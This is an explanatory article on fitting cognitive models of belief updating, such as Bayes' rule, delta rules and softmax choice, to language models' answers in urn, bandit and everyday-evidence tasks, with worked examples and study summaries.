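# Fitting cognitive models of belief updating to language models

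## Why and how a cognitive model is fitted to a language model

A cognitive model is a set of equations that predicts someone's next answer from what they have seen so far. Psychologists have long used such models to study how people learn from evidence. They write down several possible rules for how people change their minds, then check which rule's predictions come closest to the answers people gave. Since about 2023, researchers have done the same with large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

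A language model receives a text, the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the network's billions of numerical weights, which stay fixed during these experiments. The experimenter describes a game in the prompt, asks for an answer, adds the answer and its outcome to the text, and submits the longer text again. If the answers shift as the record grows, the model is learning from the prompt alone, which researchers call in-context learning. The fitted rules describe this process. A person who watches balls being drawn from an urn must later rely on memory, whereas the language model receives the complete list of draws with every question. A rule that carries forward a single running estimate is therefore a less obvious guess about a language model than about a person, though it may still describe the model's answers well.

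"Belief" here means the probability or expected value that a model's answers or choices imply, with no claim about inner experience. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a single number can account for many different answers about the same case. It uses 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in transcripts of a deduction game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Models gave 16 different outputs for each case, including stated probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets at given odds. Smolin and Wilder inferred one number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put the held-out answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, so a rule fitted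 to a weaker model's answers to one type of question may be a poor guide to its answers to another.

### Bayes' rule and the two urns

Bayes' rule is the usual standard for how far a belief should move. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

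ln(p_new / (1 − p_new)) = ln(p_old / (1 − p_old)) + ln(likelihood ratio)

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9 and about −2.2 when p is 0.1. A given piece of evidence always moves the log-odds by the same amount, but how far it moves the probability depends on the starting point. In an example from *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference*, a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the probability by 0.17 if the odds were even, but by only 0.04 if they were ten to one. Both steps are 0.69 in log-odds. The shifts in log-odds from separate pieces of evidence add up, provided the pieces are independent given whether the hypothesis is true.

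For example, one urn holds 70% red balls and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. Someone tosses a coin to choose an urn, then draws four balls from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. The balls drawn are red, red, blue and red, in that order. What is the probability that they came from the mostly red urn?

The coin makes the prior 0.5, or log-odds of 0. A red ball is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as probable from the red-rich urn, so it adds ln 2.33 = 0.847. A blue ball subtracts the same amount, so the belief depends only on how many more red balls than blue have been drawn. After each of the four draws, the log-odds are 0.847, 1.694, 0.847 and 1.694, and the belief in the red-rich urn is 0.70, 0.845, 0.70 and 0.845.

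A model that calculates beliefs this way, from a stated prior and stated likelihoods, is called a Bayesian observer. It serves as a reference for language models, which come near it but don't match it. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models from five families that had been trained only to predict text, and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian answer, and that deviations persisted even when the prompt told the models to update by Bayes' rule. Most of the work of fitting a cognitive model is describing deviations like these.

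### Four families of rule

The delta rule moves an estimate by a fixed fraction of the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the estimate led one to expect:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The fraction α is the learning rate, and the standard case is the Rescorla-Wagner model, published in 1972 to describe conditioning. In the urn example, suppose a red ball counts as 1 and a blue ball as 0, the estimate starts at 0.5, and α is 0.3. The first red ball leaves an error of 0.5, so the estimate rises by 0.15 to 0.65. The remaining draws bring it to 0.755, 0.529 and 0.670. The estimate tracks the recent share of red balls, and it is the modeller who chooses to interpret it as a belief about the urn. Over hundreds of draws from the red-rich urn, it would hover around 0.7, while the Bayesian belief would approach 1.

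A distorted Bayesian observer adds the log prior odds and the log likelihood ratio after multiplying the first by a prior weight w_P and the second by an evidence weight w_E. When both weights are 1, this is Bayes' rule. An evidence weight of 0.5 halves every step in log-odds, and the urn beliefs become 0.604, 0.70, 0.604, 0.70. The urn example cannot be used to measure the prior weight, because its log prior odds are 0 and stay 0 whatever the weight.

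In a memory model, the weight of a draw depends on its place in the sequence. A positive memory-decay parameter, λ, gives recent draws more weight, a negative λ gives early draws more weight, and a λ of zero weights all draws equally. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to people and language models trying to find the one biased button among four (*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, 2026).

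Noisy sampling models explain why the same question can get different answers on different occasions. They assume that the respondent imagines a few cases and reports the share in which the hypothesis holds. If the underlying probability is 0.845 and the respondent imagines five cases, the answer will usually be 0.8 or 1.0, and the model has to predict this variation too.

Changing the order of the draws distinguishes some of these rules. The table gives, after each ball, the belief that the urn is the red-rich one, first for the original sequence and then with the blue ball moved to the end.

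| Rule | Order of draws | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 | Ball 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian observer | red, red, blue, red | 0.700 | 0.845 | 0.700 | 0.845 |
| Delta rule, α = 0.3 | red, red, blue, red | 0.650 | 0.755 | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| Evidence weight 0.5 | red, red, blue, red | 0.604 | 0.700 | 0.604 | 0.700 |
| Bayesian observer | red, red, red, blue | 0.700 | 0.845 | 0.927 | 0.845 |
| Delta rule, α = 0.3 | red, red, red, blue | 0.650 | 0.755 | 0.829 | 0.580 |
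| Evidence weight 0.5 | red, red, red, blue | 0.604 | 0.700 | 0.781 | 0.700 |

The Bayesian observer ends at 0.845 in both orders because the surplus of red is the same. Putting the blue ball last lowers the delta rule's final value from 0.670 to 0.580. In the original order, the delta rule and the half-weight observer finish only 0.03 apart, a difference that ordinary noise in the answers could easily hide. With the blue ball last, the gap is 0.12.

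### Setting the parameters

The values 0.3 and 0.5 above are illustrations. In a study, the researcher estimates them from the language model's answers, so each rule must also specify how a belief turns into an answer. Suppose the language model has to name an urn after every ball, and names the red-rich urn with a probability equal to its belief in that urn. In the original sequence, it names the red-rich urn all four times. Under the Bayesian observer, the probability of those four answers, called their likelihood, is 0.70 × 0.845 × 0.70 × 0.845, or 0.35. Under the delta rule with α at 0.3, the likelihood is 0.17.

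Fitting a model means choosing the values of its free parameters that maximize the likelihood. For the delta rule, the likelihood is 0.10 at α = 0.1, peaks at about 0.21 near α = 0.52, and falls to zero at α = 1, where the rule would assign probability 1 to the blue-rich urn right after the blue ball. Even with the best α, the delta rule gives these answers a lower probability than the Bayesian observer does, although the Bayesian observer has no free parameters.

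Four answers are too few to conclude much from, though. If the distorted observer's evidence weight is free to vary, the likelihood rises towards 1 as the weight increases and never peaks, because all four answers name the urn the evidence favours and a heavier weight makes those answers more probable. To estimate the weight, the researcher needs many sequences, including some where the model's answers go against the balance of the evidence.

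With many answers the likelihood becomes a product of many numbers below 1, small enough for a computer to round to zero. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a standard guide for psychologists, therefore recommend working with its logarithm, which is a sum:

log-likelihood = Σ ln p(answer t | everything seen before answer t, parameters)

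A search algorithm looks for the parameter values that maximize this sum. It can get stuck at a local maximum, so Wilson and Collins advise starting it from several places and keeping the best result. They also distinguish between using the result for parameter estimation and using it for model comparison. Parameter estimation means assuming one rule and finding the values that fit it best, such as its learning rate. Model comparison means finding which of several rules describes the answers best. Raw likelihood is misleading for model comparison because a rule with more free parameters will almost always fit the same data better.

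The link from belief to answer varies with the task. For choices, most studies add a parameter, b, for choice sharpness. At b = 0 the choices are random, and as b grows the model picks the higher-valued option more reliably. For numerical answers such as "0.72", researchers commonly assume that the stated log-odds scatter evenly around the predicted log-odds. Maximising the likelihood is then equivalent to ordinary linear regression.

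### Where the practice came from

The best-known early example, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023), treated OpenAI's GPT-3 as a participant in psychology experiments. In the first tests, GPT-3 solved six of twelve classic written puzzles, and its six errors were ones that people commonly make. Binz and Schulz did not trust this result, partly because the puzzles were probably in GPT-3's training data and partly because small changes to them made GPT-3 answer badly. For example, one puzzle states that 15% of a city's cabs are blue and the other 85% are green. When asked how probable it was that the cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%.

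So Binz and Schulz turned to tasks that a program generates afresh each time. In one, the player sees four payouts from two slot machines and then makes either one or six choices. GPT-3 did better than people, averaging 2.72 points per choice below the best option, compared with 3.24 for the human players. But when they fitted regressions to the first free choice, they found that GPT-3 followed the difference in payouts, with no detectable effect of how many choices were left. People explore more when they have more choices left, because they can still use what they learn. In the 2022 preprint, Binz and Schulz also reported that GPT-3 tended to repeat the option it had seen more often. They suspected this was a side effect of training on text, where a recent phrase is likely to come up again.

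Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, credited this work with spurring the use of psychological frameworks to test language models, but argued that the field had to look beyond human biases. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, ran 35 models through seven experiments. Their ten behavioural measures included learning rates from a fitted delta rule, and prior and evidence weights from an urn task close to the one above. They wanted more than scores because models can score the same but behave differently. In a game about how far to inflate a balloon before it bursts, for example, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and its chat version earned the same score with opposite approaches to risk. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, fitted delta rules to an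 early Claude model, with separate learning rates for outcomes that were better or worse than expected.

The main practical reason for fitting a cognitive model to a language model is limited access. Companies keep the weights and training data of many leading systems private, so behaviour is often the only evidence an outsider has, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out. Psychologists have studied the human mind under much the same constraint for decades.

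### Three levels of explanation

Ku and colleagues consider what sort of explanation a fitted rule provides, using three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level concerns how physical parts carry out those steps. For a bird in flight, these would be the laws of lift and drag, the pattern of flapping, and the muscles and bones.

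For the urns, the problem is to infer the urn from the draws, and Bayes' rule is the ideal solution. At least two algorithms can compute it. One multiplies the odds after every ball, while the other keeps a count of red minus blue and converts it into a probability when an answer is needed. Both give 0.845 after the fourth ball and agree at every earlier step, so answers to this task can't show which algorithm produced them. In a language model, the implementation would be the weights and the activity they produce.

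The Bayesian observer belongs to the computational level. Delta rules and memory models look more like algorithms, and Wilson and Collins describe models of behaviour as "algorithmic hypotheses". A good fit supports such a hypothesis only against rivals that predict different answers. An evidence weight of 0.5 means only that the answers moved half as far as Bayes' rule requires, and it does not explain why. Ku and colleagues consider such deviations useful because they show which behaviour needs an explanation at another level.

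A language model's answers sometimes reflect its training and have little to do with updating. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A similar bias could shift stated probabilities towards familiar figures such as 0.7 or 0.8, which would distort the parameters of an updating rule fitted to them. Researchers who have the weights can look inside the network for the quantities that a fitted rule assumes. Those without the weights have to find tasks on which the candidate rules make different predictions, as the delta rule and the Bayesian observer do when the blue ball comes last.

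## Choosing a task and reading out the belief

Before fitting a cognitive model, a researcher must decide what evidence to show the language model and how to turn its answers into a belief. These decisions can matter more than which language model is tested. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured how far one sentence of evidence moved the probabilities given by 15 configurations (a configuration is a model with particular settings). The average movement ranged from 16 to 29 percentage points across configurations. But asking for five estimates instead of one cut one model's average movement from 20 points to 6.

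With urns, the researcher knows the prior and the likelihoods, and can calculate exactly how far the belief should move. But urn problems are textbook exercises, which a capable model can recognise and solve by arithmetic. Jhang used everyday evidence instead. Each of 240 items had an image caption, a statement about the scene, one sentence that made the statement more likely and one that made it less likely. The labels on these sentences give only the direction in which the belief should move, so Jhang could measure how far a model's belief moved but not whether it moved too far.

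A third approach is to ask the model for its own prior and likelihoods, calculate the posterior they imply, and compare that with the posterior the model gives. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) did this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, repeating a 2019 experiment on people by Cao and colleagues. The approach needs no correct answer, but it tests only whether a model's answers are consistent with one another.

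### Four readouts

| Readout | What one answer provides | What it leaves open | Models that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | The option picked | How strongly the model favours it | Any |
| Stated probability | A number | Differences smaller than the rounding | Any that follows instructions |
| Token probabilities | The chance of each possible answer | The belief behind that chance | Open-weight models, and closed ones whose provider supplies the numbers |
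| Probe of internal activations | An estimate of a quantity from activity inside the network | Whether the network uses that quantity | Open-weight models |

A model's choice depends on its belief and on how high that belief must be before it acts. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision in three forms: as a probability threshold of one third, as a warning that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet that wins two points or loses one. In all three, the model should act when the probability is above one third. Weaker models acted at different beliefs depending on the wording, and often needed a higher belief to bet. In a betting task, a researcher could mistake that reluctance for a low belief. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

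Token probabilities provide more information per answer than choices do. If a model choosing between two options always outputs the more probable token, its choice flips when the probability of one option rises from 0.49 to 0.51, but stays the same when it rises from 0.01 to 0.49. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2025) measured the advantage by asking GPT-4o to buy one of two brands of nappies or neither, 1,000 times at each of 16 prices. In each response they found the first token that settled the choice, such as the "P" of "Pampers", and rescaled the probabilities of the three options at that point to add up to 1.

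This rescaled probability is exactly the chance that the model picks an option, given the text already written. Its average over many runs therefore equals the share of runs in which the model picks that option, provided the software samples tokens at their original probabilities. But the probability varies much less from run to run than the choices do, with a variance of 0.0046 compared with 0.1109, so an estimate from choices would need about 24 times as many runs to be equally precise.

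The probability that a model names an urn is not the same as its belief about that urn. A model with a belief of 0.7 that always names the likelier urn would put a probability near 1 on that urn's name. Written reasoning causes a similar problem, because it may settle the answer before the model generates the answer token. When Jhang asked GPT-4.1 mini for five weighted estimates, the model apparently drafted them in prose and then copied them into its final list in 76% of responses, which left almost no uncertainty in the list's digits.

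Another way to use token probabilities is to supply two complete answers and calculate the probability the model assigns to each. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, divided the probability of one answer by the sum for both. This works with any open-weight model, but a share of 90% doesn't mean the model would often write that answer on its own, since it might nearly always write something other than the two supplied answers.

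Stated probabilities are easier to collect, and they work well for capable models. Smolin and Wilder used a single stated probability to predict a model's other answers. For the best models, this achieved over 90% of the above-chance accuracy they got by using all the remaining answers together. It did much worse for weak models. Models trained only to continue text may not answer sensibly when asked for a probability, and Imran and colleagues read token probabilities from theirs.

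A probe is a small statistical model trained to predict a quantity, such as the Bayesian log-odds, from the activity in one layer of a language model. If the probe succeeds, that layer contains the information, but the language model may not use it when answering. The probe's estimate can also differ from the language model's stated probability.

### How a language model differs from a human participant

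Since the experimenter resubmits the record with every question, they have to decide whether to include the model's earlier answers. Vitali and Banaji included them. In their first study, they described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and told the model that one of them had performed surgery. In half the sessions, the model first estimated what percentage of doctors and nurses perform surgery. Claude then put the probability that this person was the doctor at 100% in all 210 sessions. When the question about percentages came last, its median answer was 95%. The order of questions also affected people, but less.

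Jhang avoided this by asking for the prior and the posterior in separate calls. The cost is that an "update" is then the difference between two independent answers, and both are noisy. Repeating an identical question changed the answer by 9.6 points on average for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and by 2.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Much of the apparent movement in the wrong direction was small enough to be noise of this kind. Jhang's main measure of movement leaves the prior out altogether. If p₀ is the prior, p₊ the answer after the strengthening sentence and p₋ the answer after the weakening one, then

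movement = ½[(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] = ½(p₊ − p₋)

Repeated sessions with one model can't be treated as separate participants. Vitali and Banaji collected 420 sessions per model in their first study and compared them with the answers of 294 people. Adding people to a sample gives a better estimate of the population they come from, but adding sessions only shows more precisely how one model answers one prompt. To generalise to other prompts and models, a study needs more items and more models. Jhang and Liu and colleagues accordingly calculated their margins of error by resampling the items or groups of related items, and reported each model separately.

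Sessions that share text are not even independent of one another. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then drew several probability estimates from each piece. About half the variation in the estimates came from which piece of reasoning they followed. If n answers come in groups of m, and the correlation within a group is ρ, they are worth about

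n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Five estimates from each of five pieces of reasoning, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 8 independent estimates instead of 25.

Experimenters measure how inconsistent a person's choices are, but they partly set a language model's inconsistency through the decoding temperature, T. The software divides the scores of all possible tokens by T before converting them into probabilities. For a choice between two single-token answers, this divides the log-odds of the choice by T. A model that names the red-rich urn with probability 0.70 at T = 1 would name it with probability 0.845 at T = 0.5, 0.604 at T = 2, and every time at T = 0. Halving the temperature doubles the fitted choice sharpness, although the model itself is unchanged. Jhang set the temperature to 0.6 where possible but could not control it for models reached through companies' command-line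 tools, so differences in choice sharpness between those models would partly reflect their default settings.

With extended reasoning, a model given the urns and their proportions can write out Bayes' rule and calculate 0.845, so a fit to its answers would mostly measure its arithmetic. Jhang's everyday sentences offer nothing to calculate, and extra reasoning made little difference there. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash moved 26.6 points on its low reasoning setting and 28.3 on its high one. The right setting depends on the research question. A researcher studying quick judgments should switch reasoning off, while one studying how a product behaves should use the setting its customers use.

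### How the question changes the update

Jhang introduced the new evidence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. In the seven configurations where Jhang compared the rates, answers also moved in the wrong direction more often with the second wording. For OLMo-2-7B, another small open model, the share of answers that did so rose from 16% to 22%. A distorted Bayesian observer could represent the smaller movement as a lower evidence weight, as if the model discounted hearsay, but a lower positive weight cannot reverse the direction of an update.

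One item suggests a possible explanation. The scene showed college football players, and the new sentence claimed that they were all 10 years old. A Gemma model's probability for the statement fell from 80% to 0% when the prompt presented this claim as fact, but rose to 100% when "someone said" it. In the second case, the model seems to have rejected the claim as incompatible with the scene.

The number of estimates mattered more. Jhang asked for a single probability in half the trials. In the other half, Jhang asked for five probabilities with weights and averaged them, to get fewer extreme answers (5% or below, or 95% or above).

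| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Asking for five estimates worked as intended, but it made the two small models look far less responsive to evidence. Part of this drop came from averaging the estimates. When Jhang used only the estimate with the highest weight, Qwen3-8B lost 4.6 points of movement instead of 7.9, but this didn't help for OLMo-2-7B. Since there is no correct size for these updates, the experiment can't show which format measures belief better.

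Asking several questions at once also changes the answers. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other locations, either in a separate call for each location or in one call for all of them. In the single call, the model's earlier answers were part of the context for each new one. This produced smoother curves that fitted the given points less well. Warning the model that many curves could fit the data made the separate answers more varied, especially where the data left the most uncertainty, but had much less effect in the single call. Naming the wrong type of curve in the prompt pulled the predictions towards that type, much as a mistaken prior would.

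Lei and Cooper then revealed the points one at a time and measured confidence by the probability of the tokens in each predicted number. Each new point on a noise-free curve can only rule curves out, so an ideal observer's range of possible curves never widens, but the models' confidence fell at first and recovered later. Confidence reached its minimum sooner when the most informative points came first, and the same points could lead to different final predictions in a different order. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating curves, ended in the same state in every order. A researcher who uses only one order can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of its position.

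The layout of the evidence can affect how much weight a model gives it. Liu and colleagues gave four small open-weight models 160 words from a single source, either as one record or as four, with the words in the same order. Splitting the text raised the share of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 points, though some of this probably came from the extra headers and labels. In a stricter comparison, where both versions had six slots, identical labels and the same length, the effects of splitting or merging records shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points. An urn experiment that lists four draws on one line may therefore produce a different evidence weight from one that sends four separate messages.

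Averaging over different orders is a common precaution, but the average can be misleading. In another test with invented products, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B text from four independent sources. Using four records instead of one raised the share of the supported answer by 41 points in the original order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order. The average was a drop of about 4 points, which is far from the result in either order. The same caution applies to the order of answer options. Vitali and Banaji found that swapping the order in which a man and a woman appeared changed the models' ratings of a third person's reasoning, but not people's ratings.

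### Answers at the ceiling

Extreme answers can make a fit impossible. In Vitali and Banaji's second study, a man and a woman worked for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant, and one of them had spoken to air traffic control. The posterior was at least 95% in 75.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 89.3% of Claude's. Nearly all the likelihood ratios were infinite because the models estimated that 0% of flight attendants speak to air traffic control.

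An infinite likelihood ratio implies a posterior of 100% for any prior above 0%. Any positive evidence weight gives the same prediction, since half of infinity is still infinity, so these answers can't be used to estimate the evidence weight or the prior weight. Vitali and Banaji concluded that both models performed the task accurately, but a model could do about as well by ignoring its prior and answering close to 100% whenever a clue looked decisive. Weaker clues would have made a better test. For example, Cao and colleagues had also asked people about someone who performed CPR, which both doctors and nurses do.

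A prior at the ceiling is just as troublesome. If a model starts at 100%, supporting evidence has no room to raise the answer, and the measured update is zero however strong the evidence is. Evidence against the statement can lower the answer, but the size of the step in log-odds is undefined because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. Researchers often replace 100% with a number just below it, and the result then depends on which number they pick. Suppose the answer falls from 100% to 90%, and Bayes' rule calls for a step of 2.4 in log-odds:

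| Value used in place of 100% | Step in log-odds | Implied evidence weight |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.40 | 1.0 |
| 99.9% | 4.71 | 2.0 |
| 99.99% | 7.01 | 2.9 |

So the same answers could describe a perfect Bayesian or a model that overreacts threefold. Rounding causes problems at slightly lower probabilities. Starting from 95%, one red ball from the earlier urns should raise the belief to 97.8%. A model that answers in multiples of five must either stay at 95%, which looks like no update, or go to 100%, which is an infinite one. Leaving out the extreme priors avoids the arithmetic problem, but it discards the cases in which the model was most certain, where it may follow a different updating rule.

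### A checklist for a usable design

- Pilot the items, and keep those where both the prior and the Bayesian posterior lie roughly between 10% and 90%.
- Include evidence of several strengths, for and against, and none that is decisive.
- Collect at least two readouts on some of the items, and check that they lead to the same conclusion.
- Vary the order of the evidence and of the answer options, and report each order as well as the average.
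- Keep the layout and length of the evidence constant, unless they are what the study is about.
- Decide whether the model sees its own earlier answers, and try the alternative on a small sample.
- Record the model version, decoding temperature, sampling filters and reasoning setting.
- Repeat some identical prompts to measure the noise, but base the sample size on items and models, not runs.

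## Fitting delta rules to choices

In most studies that fit a delta rule to a language model, the model plays a bandit task, in which it repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and learns their payouts only by playing. Its beliefs are the payouts it expects from each machine. The researcher sees only the choices and has to infer from them how much each win or loss changed those beliefs. The main weakness of this method is that quite different learners can make nearly the same choices.

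### From outcomes to choices

In the Rescorla-Wagner model, each machine has its own value, V. After each play, the delta rule updates only the played machine's value, adding the learning rate, α, times the prediction error.

The softmax rule then turns the values into choice probabilities, where the sum runs over all the machines on offer:

P(a) = exp(b × V(a)) / Σ exp(b × V(k))

For two machines, the log-odds of choosing the first are b × (V₁ − V₂). If the choice sharpness b is 10 and the first machine's value is higher by 0.1, the log-odds are 1, which is a probability of 0.73. Because b multiplies a difference in value, its size depends on the units of reward. If a researcher codes a 50-cent win as 50 instead of 0.5, the fitted b becomes 100 times smaller and the predictions stay the same.

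A common extension uses separate learning rates for outcomes that are better and worse than expected. The value moves by α₊ times the prediction error after a better outcome and by α₋ times the error after a worse one. Schubert and colleagues fitted this version to an early Claude model and found average rates of 0.87 for α₊ and 0.10 for α₋. The machines in their task paid either 0.5 dollars or nothing, and the values started at the average reward, 0.25.

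Suppose the model plays machine R and wins. The prediction error is 0.25, so R's value rises by 0.87 × 0.25, to 0.468. If R then pays nothing, the error is −0.468, and the value falls by a tenth of that, to 0.421. This is still well above the 0.25 of an untried machine B, and R would fall below B only after six losses in a row following the win. With a learning rate of 0.5 for both positive and negative errors, R's value would rise to 0.375 after the win and fall to 0.188, below B, after one loss.

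The choices can therefore tell the two versions apart. This table gives the probability of choosing R over B, with b set at 10.

| Choice | Outcomes so far | Rates of 0.87 and 0.10 | Both rates 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | R won | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 3 | R won, then lost | 0.85 | 0.35 |

If the model picks R all three times, the likelihood is 0.38 with unequal rates and 0.14 with equal ones.

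### Priors and pooling

In a short game, the estimate of b can run off towards infinity, just as the evidence weight did with only four urn answers. Researchers therefore often add a prior, a distribution that expresses which parameter values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. They then maximize

log-likelihood + log prior

which is called maximum a posteriori estimation. For the learning rates, Schubert and colleagues used a beta distribution with both of its parameters at 1.1. It is nearly flat between 0 and 1 but drops to zero at either end. Moving a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the log prior by 0.32, so the fit will prefer 0.99 if it makes the choices just 1.4 times as probable. Their prior for b was a gamma distribution, which excludes negative values and makes very large ones less plausible.

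The researcher must also decide which choices share parameters. Schubert and colleagues fitted each game separately and averaged the results. Fitting one set of parameters to all the games gives steadier estimates but hides any differences between games. Hierarchical estimation is a compromise that gives each game its own parameters but treats them as draws from a common distribution, whose mean and spread are estimated at the same time. This pulls the estimates for games with little information towards the group mean. The spread describes how people differ when the players are human, but mostly reflects chance in the payouts and token sampling when one language model plays repeated games.

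The starting values also matter. If they and the worst outcome are both 0, a machine's estimated value cannot fall below that of an untried one. The rule then cannot predict, except by chance, that the model will switch to an untried machine after a run of losses.

### Learning more from wins than from losses

In the main experiment by Schubert and colleagues, Claude played 50 games of 96 choices. Each game had four casinos with two machines each, and Claude visited each casino 24 times in a random order. In two casinos the machines were equally good, winning either 25% or 75% of the time. In the other two, one machine won 25% of the time and the other 75%. The prompt listed all earlier plays and their payouts. Claude learned, as the average reward it missed by not picking the better machine fell from 0.09 dollars on the first visit to 0.05 dollars on the last.

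The version with two learning rates described the choices much better than the version with one. A comparison using BIC, which penalizes the extra parameter, gave it an average probability of 0.93. People playing the same game in an earlier study had also learned more from outcomes that were better than expected, but the difference was smaller. The February 2024 preprint lists the language model as Claude v1.3, while the version Schubert and colleagues published later that year lists it as Claude 1.2 and gives learning rates of 0.86 and 0.08. The published version also reports the same asymmetry in seven other models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and four versions of Llama 2.

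In a second experiment, some casinos also revealed what the other machine would have paid. Schubert and colleagues gave the rule four learning rates, for good and bad surprises on the chosen and unchosen machines. Good surprises again had more effect for the chosen machine, while bad surprises had more effect for the unchosen one. A simpler rule fitted even better, with one rate for outcomes that supported the choice (the chosen machine did well or the other did badly) and another for outcomes that counted against it. Supporting outcomes had more effect, a pattern psychologists call confirmation bias in people.

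A third experiment mixed Claude's own plays with plays by someone else, in lines such as "someone else played Machine H and received 1.0 point". The best-fitting rule had two learning rates for Claude's own plays, 0.36 and 0.08 in the published version, and a single rate for the other person's plays. The asymmetry disappeared when the outcome didn't follow from Claude's choice, even though the text of the record barely changed.

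To find out whether the asymmetry is a defect, Schubert and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on slot-machine games alone. They drew new winning probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 for every training game and adjusted the weights to increase the total reward. The networks therefore had to learn how to learn within each game, which is called meta-reinforcement learning. With their weights fixed after training, they did better than both Claude and people. Fits to their choices showed the same three results: more learning from good surprises about the chosen machine, more learning from bad surprises about unchosen machines, and no asymmetry when someone else chose.

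Schubert and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry may be a rational response to such games. Earlier simulations with delta rules give this some support, since optimistic rates earned more when wins were rare, although pessimistic rates earned more when wins were common. But networks trained in this way come close to Bayesian inference, and a Bayesian who starts with all winning probabilities equally likely gives wins and losses equal weight, expecting a winning probability of (w + 1)/(n + 2) after w wins in n plays. If a delta rule fitted to such a learner has unequal rates, they may describe how it chooses and not how it learns.

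### Values that depend on the alternative

A delta rule also needs an assumption about what counts as a reward. People often judge a payout by comparing it with what the alternative paid. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri tested whether language models do this too in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). They grouped eight machines into four fixed pairs with average payouts of 15 and 18 dollars, 21 and 24, 27 and 30, and 33 and 36. After 20 rounds in which the model saw what both machines in a pair paid, it chose between machines from different pairs.

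GPT-4 Turbo tended to prefer the 18-dollar machine, which was the better one in its pair, to the 21-dollar machine, which was the worse one in its pair. It made this mistake only when the difference in payout was small. The bias grew when the record stated how much more one machine had paid than the other. With that record, Llama-2-70B chose the 33-dollar machine over the 18-dollar one in only 6 of 30 games. Asking the models to estimate each machine's expected payout before choosing removed the bias, so the record already contained the information they needed.

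In a larger study, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, ran four models through five such tasks and fitted a delta rule that learns from a blend of two rewards:

reward used by the rule = (1 − ω) × absolute reward + ω × relative reward

The absolute reward is the payout's position between the lowest and highest payouts seen so far in the game, from 0 to 1. The relative reward is its position between the payouts in the current round alone, so the better of two machines gets 1 and the worse gets 0. The weight ω averaged 0.131 with a plain record and 0.264 with a record that spelled out the comparisons. For payouts between 15 and 36 dollars, these weights give the following values:

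| ω | 18 dollars, better in its pair | 21 dollars, worse in its pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 0.131 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.264 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

At the lower weight, the machines' learned values are nearly equal, and at the higher weight, the wrong machine's value is clearly higher. As expected, spelling out the comparisons also raised the models' accuracy from 75% to 82% in the original pairs, where relative and absolute rewards mostly agree, but lowered it from 77% to 73% in the new pairs. Gemma-7b, a model without chat training, also showed the bias, and its internal activity contained traces of relative value.

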